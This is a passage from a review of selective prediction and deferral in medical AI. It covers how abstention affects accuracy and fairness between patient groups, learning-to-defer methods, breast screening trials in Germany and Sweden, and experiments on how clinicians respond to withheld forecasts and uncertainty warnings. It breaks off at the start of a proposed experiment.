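Abstention has greater drawbacks when a model is weak. In *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients with a first episode of psychosis would be free of major symptoms after four or ten weeks of treatment. They estimated how unstable each probability was by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. They then used a set of rules to sort the predictions by probability and instability into seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission".

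The table gives the median over six versions of the task, which differ in forecast length and the amount of data available.

| Forecasts shown to the doctor | Share of patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| "Probable" and "definite" only | 48% | 86% |
| "Definite" only | 16% | 95% |

The 95% accuracy applies only to the one patient in six who received a forecast. The data for the ten-week forecasts covered only 72 patients, so the "definite" group had about 12. The test patients also came from the same study as the training patients, and all of them had started on the same drug.

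The figures are hard to reconcile. In one ten-week version, the model was right for 52% of all patients. It gave a "probable" or "definite" forecast for 57% of them, and was right for 73% of that group. These figures imply that only 24% of the withheld forecasts were right. Since there were two possible outcomes, reversing every withheld forecast would make 76% of them right, which is implausible. The adjustment for instability may have changed some of the forecasts, or averages over small test groups may not combine the way simple counts do. In either case, the gain from abstention itself may be smaller than it appears in the table.

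### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) showed this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one, the classifier had to find fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Patients with fluid in the training data usually also had a support device, such as a tube, visible on the image. A classifier trained on these images can learn to look for the device, and will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no device.

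Suppose such a classifier reads 1,000 X-rays. For 900 patients the device is a good clue, and for the other 100 it is misleading.

| | 900 patients, good clue | 100 patients, misleading clue | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with every answer shown | 90 (10%) | 60 (60%) | 150 (15%) |
| Answers left after abstention | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Errors among them | 20 (2.9%) | 35 (70%) | 55 (7.3%) |

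The hospital's overall error rate halves, but in the smaller group the error rate rises from 60% to 70%, and half of the patients get no answer. The gap between the two groups' error rates grows from 50 to 67 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect through the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Abstention removes cases with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve centered above zero, its right answers tend to be more confident than its wrong ones, so abstention raises accuracy. The reverse happens if the curve is centered below zero, which with two classes is the case exactly when the classifier is wrong on more than half of the group. A group whose accuracy rises can still fall behind if accuracy rises faster in the other groups.

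A lower threshold can't fix this, because the classifier makes the harmful errors with high confidence. Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained classifiers to do well on the worst-off group. The groups' accuracies before abstention became more similar, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which groups matter and labeling the training cases by group. A hardness score wouldn't help if it relied on the same misleading feature.

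Newer results from breast screening are more reassuring about overall accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and reports no systematic differences in the performance of Google's system between demographic groups. That system answers every case, so a hospital that adds abstention needs to recheck the error rate and the share of patients who receive an answer in each group, at the threshold it intends to use.

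### Are the same cases hard for doctors?

Passing a case to a doctor helps only if the doctor is less likely than the model to get it wrong. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) looked for cases that are difficult for doctors. They used photographs of the retina that several doctors had each graded for diabetic eye disease, and trained a network to predict from the photograph how much the doctors would disagree.

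One could instead train a classifier on the doctors' grades and calculate the expected disagreement from its probabilities. Raghu and colleagues prove that this gives a biased estimate when the doctors can use information that the model lacks. For example, suppose two photographs look the same to the model, but all doctors call one diseased and the other healthy because they can see details or notes that the model can't use. The classifier learns a probability of 50% for both, which would mean that half of all pairs of doctors disagree. But no two doctors disagree about either photograph, so a model trained on disagreement itself learns the correct value of zero.

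In tests, the direct method was also better at finding cases where individual doctors' grades differed from the grade that specialists had agreed on after discussing the photograph.

If doctors are likely to disagree about a case, that is a reason to ask for a second opinion, but it can also be a reason for a hospital not to pass the case from a model to a single doctor, since at least some of the doctors who disagree must be wrong. The companion paper *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) therefore estimates the chance of error separately for the algorithm and for the doctors, and assigns the doctors' effort according to the difference. This is the deferral rule derived earlier from expected losses.

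*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the two kinds of difficulty overlap. It used ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients at 20 centers in eight countries. About 14 of the 66 participating doctors assessed each patient's images, so the researchers could estimate how often doctors got each case wrong. The true diagnosis came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

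Doctors made more mistakes on cases where the model was unsure, but their error rate rose less steeply than the model's. They were therefore more accurate than the model on its least certain cases, and less accurate on its most certain ones. This means that referring uncertain cases to doctors can help even when those cases are hard for both.

An invented example with 100 patients shows the consequence.

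| Model's certainty | Patients | Model's errors | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Medium | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| High | 50 | 3 | 6 |

The model alone makes 16 errors and the doctors alone make 18. Referring the 20 uncertain patients to the doctors reduces the total to 13, with 6 errors by the doctors and 7 by the model. Referring the next 30 as well raises the total to 15, because the model makes fewer errors than the doctors on those patients.

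Konuk and colleagues found such a best share in their data. They plot the errors of the whole system, whoever made them, against the share of cases the model decides:

joint risk = (errors by the model on the cases it keeps + errors by doctors on the cases it refers) / (all cases)

This curve rises again when the model refers too many cases, unlike an ordinary risk-coverage curve, which leaves out the withheld cases. Combining the model with doctors raised the F1 score by about 4% over either alone on images from types of ultrasound machine absent from the training data, and took 75% less of the doctors' time than having them assess everyone.

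They also compared seven ways of training the model and estimating its certainty. None was clearly best, and the plain top-class probability was competitive with the more elaborate estimates, especially on data from familiar hospitals and machines. At unfamiliar hospitals, the best results required more referrals, and a threshold chosen on the original data might not work there. The comparison somewhat overstates the performance of all the methods, because it reports each with the certainty measure that worked best for it. The test group from familiar hospitals also had only 278 patients.

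### Training a model to defer

A hospital can set a referral threshold after a model is finished. Learning to defer builds referral into the training instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly*. With s = 1 for a case passed to the expert and s = 0 for a case the model keeps, they minimize the average of

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss + k)

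where k is again the loss from asking the expert. Training needs the true outcome and the expert's decision for each case. A model trained in this way can neglect cases that the expert handles well and put its limited capacity into the others. It can also keep cases on which the expert is biased or careless, even if it is unsure of them itself.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of health insurance patients. It made the combined system more accurate and fairer than a model trained only to abstain, including when the expert was biased. But the experts were simulated by other models, some of which were given extra information or a deliberate bias.

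Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated deferral as ordinary classification with one extra class, "defer". The classifier's outputs must add up to 1. The loss for each training case is the negative logarithm of the output for the true class, plus the negative logarithm of the output for "defer" if the expert got the case right.

For cases with the same features, the loss is lowest when the class outputs and the "defer" output are in proportion to the class probabilities and the expert's chance of being right. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of surviving, and the expert's forecasts are right for 80% of such patients. The weights are 0.7 for "survives", 0.3 for "dies" and 0.8 for "defer". Dividing each by their sum, 1.8, gives outputs of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the expert. With enough data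 and a flexible enough model, the method defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on photographs, messages that might contain hate speech, and chest X-rays. For the X-rays, they again used a simulated expert.

The main practical obstacle is missing expert decisions. Standard learning to defer needs each expert's decision on every training case, but hospitals usually have decisions from only one or two doctors per patient. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, treat the missing decisions as unknown quantities. Their method alternates between estimating who would be right on each case and retraining the model with those estimates. It also lets the user set the share of cases that goes to each expert, so that the model doesn't send everything to the best doctor. On standard tests,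 it did about as well as earlier methods or better.

Doctors also change jobs, and a referral rule trained on one consultant's mistakes may not suit her successor. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), Strong, Saha and colleagues describe each expert by a summary of past decisions, so the system can refer cases to a doctor who was not part of its training. A summary can reliably show that a doctor is weak on one kind of tumor only if it includes enough of the doctor's past decisions on that tumor.

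### CoDoC

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) present CoDoC, a deferral method for hospitals that can't retrain the system they have bought. For each past case, it needs the system's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It doesn't need the image or access to the system's inner workings.

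CoDoC uses these records to estimate how well the system and the clinicians did at each score level. It then finds the range of scores in which the clinicians did better. A new case with a score in that range goes to the clinicians, and the system decides the rest. The range needn't be centered on 0.5. For example, it can lie among the higher scores if clinicians are good at recognizing harmless lumps that the system scores as suspicious.

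The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms and on chest X-rays of people who might have tuberculosis. Compared with the usual double reading in a British breast screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial systems.

All of these results come from past records. They rest on the assumption that clinicians would make the same decisions if they saw only the referred cases. But cancer would be far more common among those cases than usual, and people may judge differently when disease is common. The rule also has to be fitted to local records, since the scores and the clinicians' skill vary between places.

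CoDoC treats all cases with the same score alike. A separate hardness measure might distinguish between them, but Dvijotham and colleagues did not test one.

### Breast screening in Germany

Breast screening has the best evidence on referral in daily practice. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are in short supply and find cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. The systems in the following studies use the model's own score to decide which cases to refer, without a separate measure of hardness. Their results are therefore evidence about referral in general, not about scores based on mixed outcomes or a lack of similar cases.

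Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The system's score runs from 0 for least to 1 for most suspicious, and two thresholds divide the mammograms into three groups:

- The system tags about 60% as "normal". Radiologists see the tag in their work list and still read the images.
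- It treats about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judges one of these to be harmless, an alert marks the suspicious area and asks for a second look.
- It offers no opinion on the rest.

At least one of the two radiologists used the system for 260,739 women, and neither used it for the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the system and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

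The adjustment matters a great deal because the radiologists chose whether to use the system for each mammogram. Some used it to read the "normal" mammograms quickly, then switched to their old software for the rest. Before adjustment, the figures were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, and more women were called back with the system (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists and for whether the tag was "normal" by giving the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the system. Several checks supported the result, including one in which a sham intervention had almost no effect. Still, the study was observational, so differences that nobody recorded could have affected the result.

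The alert appeared for 2,233 women whom a radiologist had judged to be healthy. The radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, 541 were called back, and 204 had cancer. More than one in three of the women called back had cancer, compared with about one in seven in the whole group that used the system. The outcomes for the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected will be clear only after two or three years.

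Much of the increase consisted of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. The adjusted rate of these cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Until the follow-up is complete, nobody knows how many women were treated for a cancer they would never have noticed.

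Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the system tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those where it gave no opinion. Eisemann and colleagues recorded no reading times without the system, so they could not measure how much time it saved overall. They calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the system.

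In that scenario, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 mammograms tagged "normal" in the group that used the system (1.3 per 10,000). In the group that didn't use it, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms tagged "normal" (2.3 per 10,000). The gap may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software. It would also appear if radiologists looked less carefully after seeing the tag, in which case the mammograms tagged "normal" in the first group contained more than 20 cancers.

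### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden avoids the problem of selection because a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the referral rule in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The system scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist reads those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists can see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they can switch on marks over suspicious areas after their own reading. They are told to call back women in the top 1% unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

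The score estimates the risk of cancer rather than the chance that the system is wrong, but here the two are nearly the same. Even if every cancer found in this group had a score of 10, only about 6% of the women with that score would have had cancer. "No cancer" is therefore the more likely answer for almost every woman, and the chance that this answer is wrong is her risk of cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarizes an analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the system and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The later results for all women are clearer. The counts of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and either within two years or before the next screening, come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

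| | With the system | Two radiologists, no system |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Called back without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9 to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

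The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin.

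Telegraph India presents the difference as a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed after screening. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also includes an increase. The trial had more than 100,000 women but only 175 interval cancers, too few to confirm a difference of this size.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% in the group with the system and 73.8% in the group without it, while specificity (the share of women without cancer who were not called back) was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at screening or in the interval, so it goes up with every additional cancer found at screening, including one that would never have caused symptoms. Random assignment should make the true number of cancers about equal in the two groups, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the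 group with the system. Most of these must be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years or not at all. The next rounds of screening should show which, since cancers found early will be missing from the later counts.

The trial compares two complete ways of working. With the system, radiologists had the scores, the marks, the instruction for the top 1% and a different allocation of second readings. The additional cancers may come mainly from the marks and the savings from the allocation, but separating the two effects would require a third group with only the marks or only the allocation. All the women had their mammograms on one type of machine, and nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so a hospital with other equipment or less experienced staff can't assume the same result.

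### Letting the system decide alone

In both PRAIM and MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Verboom and colleagues tested a bolder rule on past data. If the system is certain, it decides alone, and otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram. The data were 41,469 mammograms taken in the Dutch screening programme between 2003 and 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

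HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* reports that the best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the system's average probability of cancer for a single region of the image. So this rule also relies on the model's own probability. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the mammograms. The programme would have called back 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 either way. (HealthDay prints these figures as percentages, but 6.6% would be about 2,700 cancers, and the data contain 366.) The system was also less accurate on the mammograms with high uncertainty, as it should be if the measure is useful.

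Verboom told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that the next step should ideally be a prospective trial. Past records can't show what further tests would have found in women whom only the system would have called back.

A system that decides alone must also be right on cases that radiologists would get wrong, or at least do no worse than they would. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of the system from the Swedish trial on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial. It did not improve on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, giving its top score to 44.5% of them compared with 45.0% for the trial version.

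Some interval cancers grow after the screening and are invisible on the images, so no system could flag all of them. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of these women would have had their mammograms read by only one radiologist, because the system scored them as low risk and the original readers had also found little reason for concern. But the system gave its top score to nearly half of these mammograms, even though two radiologists had passed them as healthy. Deferral benefits from this kind of difference between model and expert.

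Software updates and new sites also affect the thresholds. During PRAIM, the manufacturer updated the software ten times and the models behind it three times. In the NHS study of Google's system, researchers ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it influence anyone's care. The scores had shifted from the earlier data, and the thresholds needed recalibration. A programme using the old thresholds from the first day would have referred a different share of women than planned.

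## Explaining doubt to clinicians: interviews and experiments

In the screening programmes, the system's score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. On a ward, the doctor sees the forecast herself, and a warning that it may be wrong helps her patient only if it leads her to a better decision. Researchers have interviewed clinicians about the warnings they want and tested how people respond to them in experiments.

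### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed well but whom a model ranked as high risk.

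The clinicians said a model's overall accuracy wasn't enough. They wanted a certainty score with each prediction, and suggested showing only the predictions with very high certainty. Many worried about alarm fatigue, in which staff grow tired of repeated prompts. They accepted that a model would sometimes do badly, as long as they could see why. Knowing which factors were behind a surprising prediction would help them decide whether to order more tests, return to the bedside or intervene. It would also help them justify the decision to patients and colleagues.

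The clinicians were less keen on seeing examples of similar patients. They thought these could help with diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short. They also pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways. A one-line summary such as "similar patients had mixed outcomes" is quicker to read than a set of examples, but a doctor could still ask what "similar" means.

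All ten already knew about machine learning in medicine, and they described what they would want from an imaginary tool. Later interview studies have similar limits. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* invited 26 clinicians and interviewed eight. Another eight declined for lack of time, and they may also have little time to read warnings. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, based mainly on interviews in Thailand about chest X-ray software, supports telling users about uncertainty. It cautions that its experienced participants may have been keener on technology than other doctors.

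Doctors also need to know what to do when a prediction is highly uncertain. Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, built a model for a rare tumor of the thymus, a gland in the chest, from the scans of 132 patients. The radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be about a new patient when nobody could enlarge the data set. Van Daalen and colleagues suggest treating an uncertain prediction like any other difficult case, by asking a colleague, ordering a biopsy or blood test, or waiting if the disease progresses slowly.

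### Turning a risk score into reasons

Houston and Cosma's hardness measures can supply reasons for doubt. Their SHAP method uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the average estimated risk in the training set and adds the patient's measures one at a time, recording how much each changes the estimate. A measure's effect can depend on which measures were added before it, so the method averages each measure's effect over all possible orders.

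Suppose the average risk of error is 20%. Knowing only that a patient's neighbors had mixed outcomes raises the estimate to 30%, knowing only that the patient is unusual raises it to 22%, and knowing both raises it to 36%. The mixed neighbors add 10 percentage points if they are considered first and 14 if they are considered second, so their contribution is the average, 12 points. Being unusual adds 6 points if considered second and 2 if considered first, so its contribution is 4. The two contributions add up to 16 points, the difference between this patient's estimated risk and the average risk.

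Houston and Cosma apply this to a neural network's forecasts for two of the sepsis patients. The forecast for patient A was less doubtful than average, and the forecast for patient B was more doubtful. In a doctor's words, the reasons might be:

| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| k-diverse neighbors | Less doubt: "Similar patients mostly had the same outcome." | More doubt: "Similar patients had mixed outcomes." |
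| Disjunct class diversity | Less doubt: "Patients who matched on the key findings mostly had the same outcome." | More doubt: "Even patients who matched on the key findings had mixed outcomes." |
| Outlierness | Slightly less doubt: "We have seen plenty of patients like this one." | More doubt: "We have seen few patients like this one." |
| Evidence conflict | More doubt: "Some findings point to death and others to survival." | Less doubt: "Most findings point the same way." |

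These sentences explain the estimated risk of error, which may itself be wrong. For patient B, outlierness raised the estimate. But in Houston and Cosma's tests on other medical data, the neural network made fewer errors on unusual patients. Both can be true, because the system combines several measures. Still, a doctor who learned from such explanations to distrust forecasts for unusual patients might discount some of the network's more reliable forecasts.

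Houston and Cosma did not show these explanations to users. They expect the explanations to help clinicians judge when to trust a model, but leave testing this to future research.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, trace doubt to individual features instead. A second network tries to reconstruct the patient's record from the classifier's internal summary of it. The method then weights each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's influence on the prediction. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. Smoking contributed 0.48 of the total doubt score of 0.916. An oncologist responded that a yes-or-no entry for smoking wasn't enough, and that doctors must know how much the man smokes. Unlike "similar patients had mixed outcomes", this explanation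 shows the doctor what to ask the patient.

### Telling people that the model abstained

Simulations of abstention usually assume that when a model gives no answer, people decide as they would without a model. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 people recruited online. Participants judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had abstained on all 80 photographs because it was unsure. For each photograph, participants saw the model's guess, a message that it had abstained, both or neither. The table shows how often they were right. The two figures for photographs shown with the guess were calculated from the published averages.

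| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the model abstained | 61.9% | about 59% |

The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred that the photograph was difficult. They didn't measure response times, which might have supported this explanation.

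Showing the model's guess without the message raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. At these rates, the guess helps overall only if it is right more than 63% of the time. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong guesses, but the model was right on 58% of all the photographs on which it would have abstained, so showing the guess would probably still have done slight harm. People followed the guess more when they were unsure, and the photographs they found hard tended to be hard for the model too.

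Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a similar test with 259 clinicians in nine US states. They read the records of real patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model. In three of these six, at least one of the model's three predictions was potentially harmful. The clinician saw, at random, either that prediction or a message that the model "defers to you".

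The results below cover only the potentially harmful predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. In either case, abstention affected clinicians' decisions, and a sepsis model that gives no answer could lead to missed cases in the same way.

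The fall in correct decisions from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The three cases without a model always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected comparisons with those cases, but not the comparison between the two groups that used the model.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had, so training might help. But those who had used one were also older and more likely to be men and to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between subgroups.

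The experiment also gave abstention an unrealistic advantage. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. In the earlier rough calculation for XGBoost on the sepsis patients, about 60% of the withheld forecasts would be correct. Clinicians would then lose many useful predictions, a loss this experiment didn't measure.

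### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

A warning can change how much people trust a model or how often they follow it without improving their decisions. According to Houston and Cosma, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people were more willing to follow a model and reported trusting it more when it gave a higher predicted probability. This is useful only if answers with higher probabilities are more often right.

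In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how often people follow a language model's advice. Participants made a series of personal-finance decisions with a model that either advised on every decision or told them it would advise on only some. The researchers chose the abstentions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference in how often participants followed the advice came from the experience of using a selective adviser.

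When the model sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing advice against one's own judgment. Self-described experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the session went on, and abstention reduced this decline. Exploratory evidence also suggested that their decisions became more accurate. However, the participants' expertise was self-rated and in finance, so the result may not apply to doctors.

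Trust can also fall after people use a model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated fetal age from scans with the help of a model and its explanations. Afterwards, their stated comfort with using such a model in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

Giving a reason for advice can improve decisions when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 92% of the time without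 a citation and 35% of the time with one.

With a citation, there were therefore 43 more correct answers per 100 disagreements in which the model was right, and 57 fewer per 100 in which it was wrong. If the citations caused all of these differences, a citation would help overall only when the model is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. But the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways.

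### The case against warnings

Doctors can ignore warnings, especially if there are many. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using a model's results because weighing them took too much effort. The Toronto clinicians suggested showing fewer messages. The finance experiment supports this for people who consider themselves experts, but withholding messages may remove help that others rely on.

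Warnings also take time to read. In the fetal-age study, clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but times varied so much that there could still be a real delay. Any second opinion or extra test that an explanation prompts will take longer than reading it, and none of these experiments measured that time.

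A warning may also shift blame onto the doctor. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* reports that clinicians who knew about a risk felt they would be personally liable for not acting quickly enough, and feared they lacked the resources to follow up the patients a model identified. These clinicians were discussing warnings about patients rather than about the model's mistakes, but a recorded message that a forecast was doubtful could raise the same worry. The Toronto clinicians, however, thought an explanation could help them defend a decision. Neither study tested how courts or hospitals would treat a doctor who followed a doubtful forecast.

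The citation results also suggest that a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. This concern may not apply to hardness measures, which can give a reason to doubt an answer, whereas a citation supports it. Wang and colleagues tested reasons for doubt with medical experts. Compared with a doubt score alone, the explanations increased the experts' confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that doctors would treat patients better.

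The reply also applies only to patients like B. For patient A, the hardness measures mostly gave reasons to trust the forecast. A patient who dies even though nearly all similar patients survived would get a wrong forecast of survival with the same reassuring explanation. The doctor might then be less likely to question the forecast than if she had seen only a probability.

### Withholding, bands and intervals

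Developers disagree about what to show when a forecast is doubtful. Kompa and colleagues describe two options: show the doctor the uncertainty and let them decide whether to disregard the forecast, or have the model abstain by itself. Withholding a doubtful forecast prevents a wrong guess from influencing the doctor. But it also hides which class the model favored and how far the case was from the threshold, and Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that doctors may replace this missing information with their own assumptions.

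van Daalen and colleagues propose a traffic light with bands for different levels of doubt. They worry that an exact score would turn into a "magic cutoff" that doctors apply without considering the patient. Their example is a measurement from PET scans, where a fixed value of 2.5 is a common way to separate benign from malignant growths, although the measurement also depends on the scanner and the patient's size and blood sugar.

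A traffic light still has cut-offs, but the developer or hospital, not the doctor, chooses them. Patients with nearly the same doubt score get different colors if a boundary falls between them, and patients at opposite ends of a band get the same color. Van Daalen and colleagues set the bands relative to each model's average doubt, so a green light from a weak model may be less reliable than an amber light from a strong one. They recommend adjusting the bands for each clinic and disease. Their doubt score, which is based on distances to known cases, can also be acceptable for a patient unlike anyone in the data if that patient is clearly closer to one class.

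Riley and colleagues favor making an interval available with each predicted probability. They compare two models that predict death after a heart attack, one built with data from 40,830 patients and the other with data from 500. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% wouldn't know that the data were also consistent with a risk more than twice as high.

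An interval also lets patients apply their own thresholds. Suppose a model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more information. A band labeled "medium doubt" wouldn't show either man the range of risk he needs to make that decision.

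Accounting for uncertainty can change the best estimate. In another of Riley and colleagues' examples, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. A single fitted model estimates it at 5.1%, but the average over models fitted to resampled data is 4.7%, so based on the average he would decide against the biopsy.

Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought an uncertainty interval might have changed the treatment and would at least have left the family better informed.

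Critics object that a probability already expresses uncertainty. If a patient hears that 30 out of 100 similar people will die within five years, a range around the 30 may confuse more than it helps. It may also increase anxiety and reduce trust in the doctor. Riley and colleagues accept that doctors shouldn't always give patients a range, and say the choice depends on the patient and the decision.

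| What the doctor sees | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "No forecast" | Which class the model favored, and how close the case was to the threshold |
| Low, medium or high doubt | Differences within a band, and the chance of error it stands for |
| Probability alone | How much the estimate would change with different training data, and why the case is hard |
| Probability with an interval | Why the case is hard, and errors from a changed population |
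| Reason based on hardness | How large the chance of error is, unless a number comes with it |

The width of a forecast's interval is more useful for deciding whether to collect more information than for judging whether the forecast is wrong. As the theory of abstention shows, a forecast with a wide interval isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether reasons based on hardness lead clinicians to better decisions than a plain probability does. A trial could give doctors the same sepsis records and the same forecasts, and randomly assign them to one of four displays:

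1. The forecast alone
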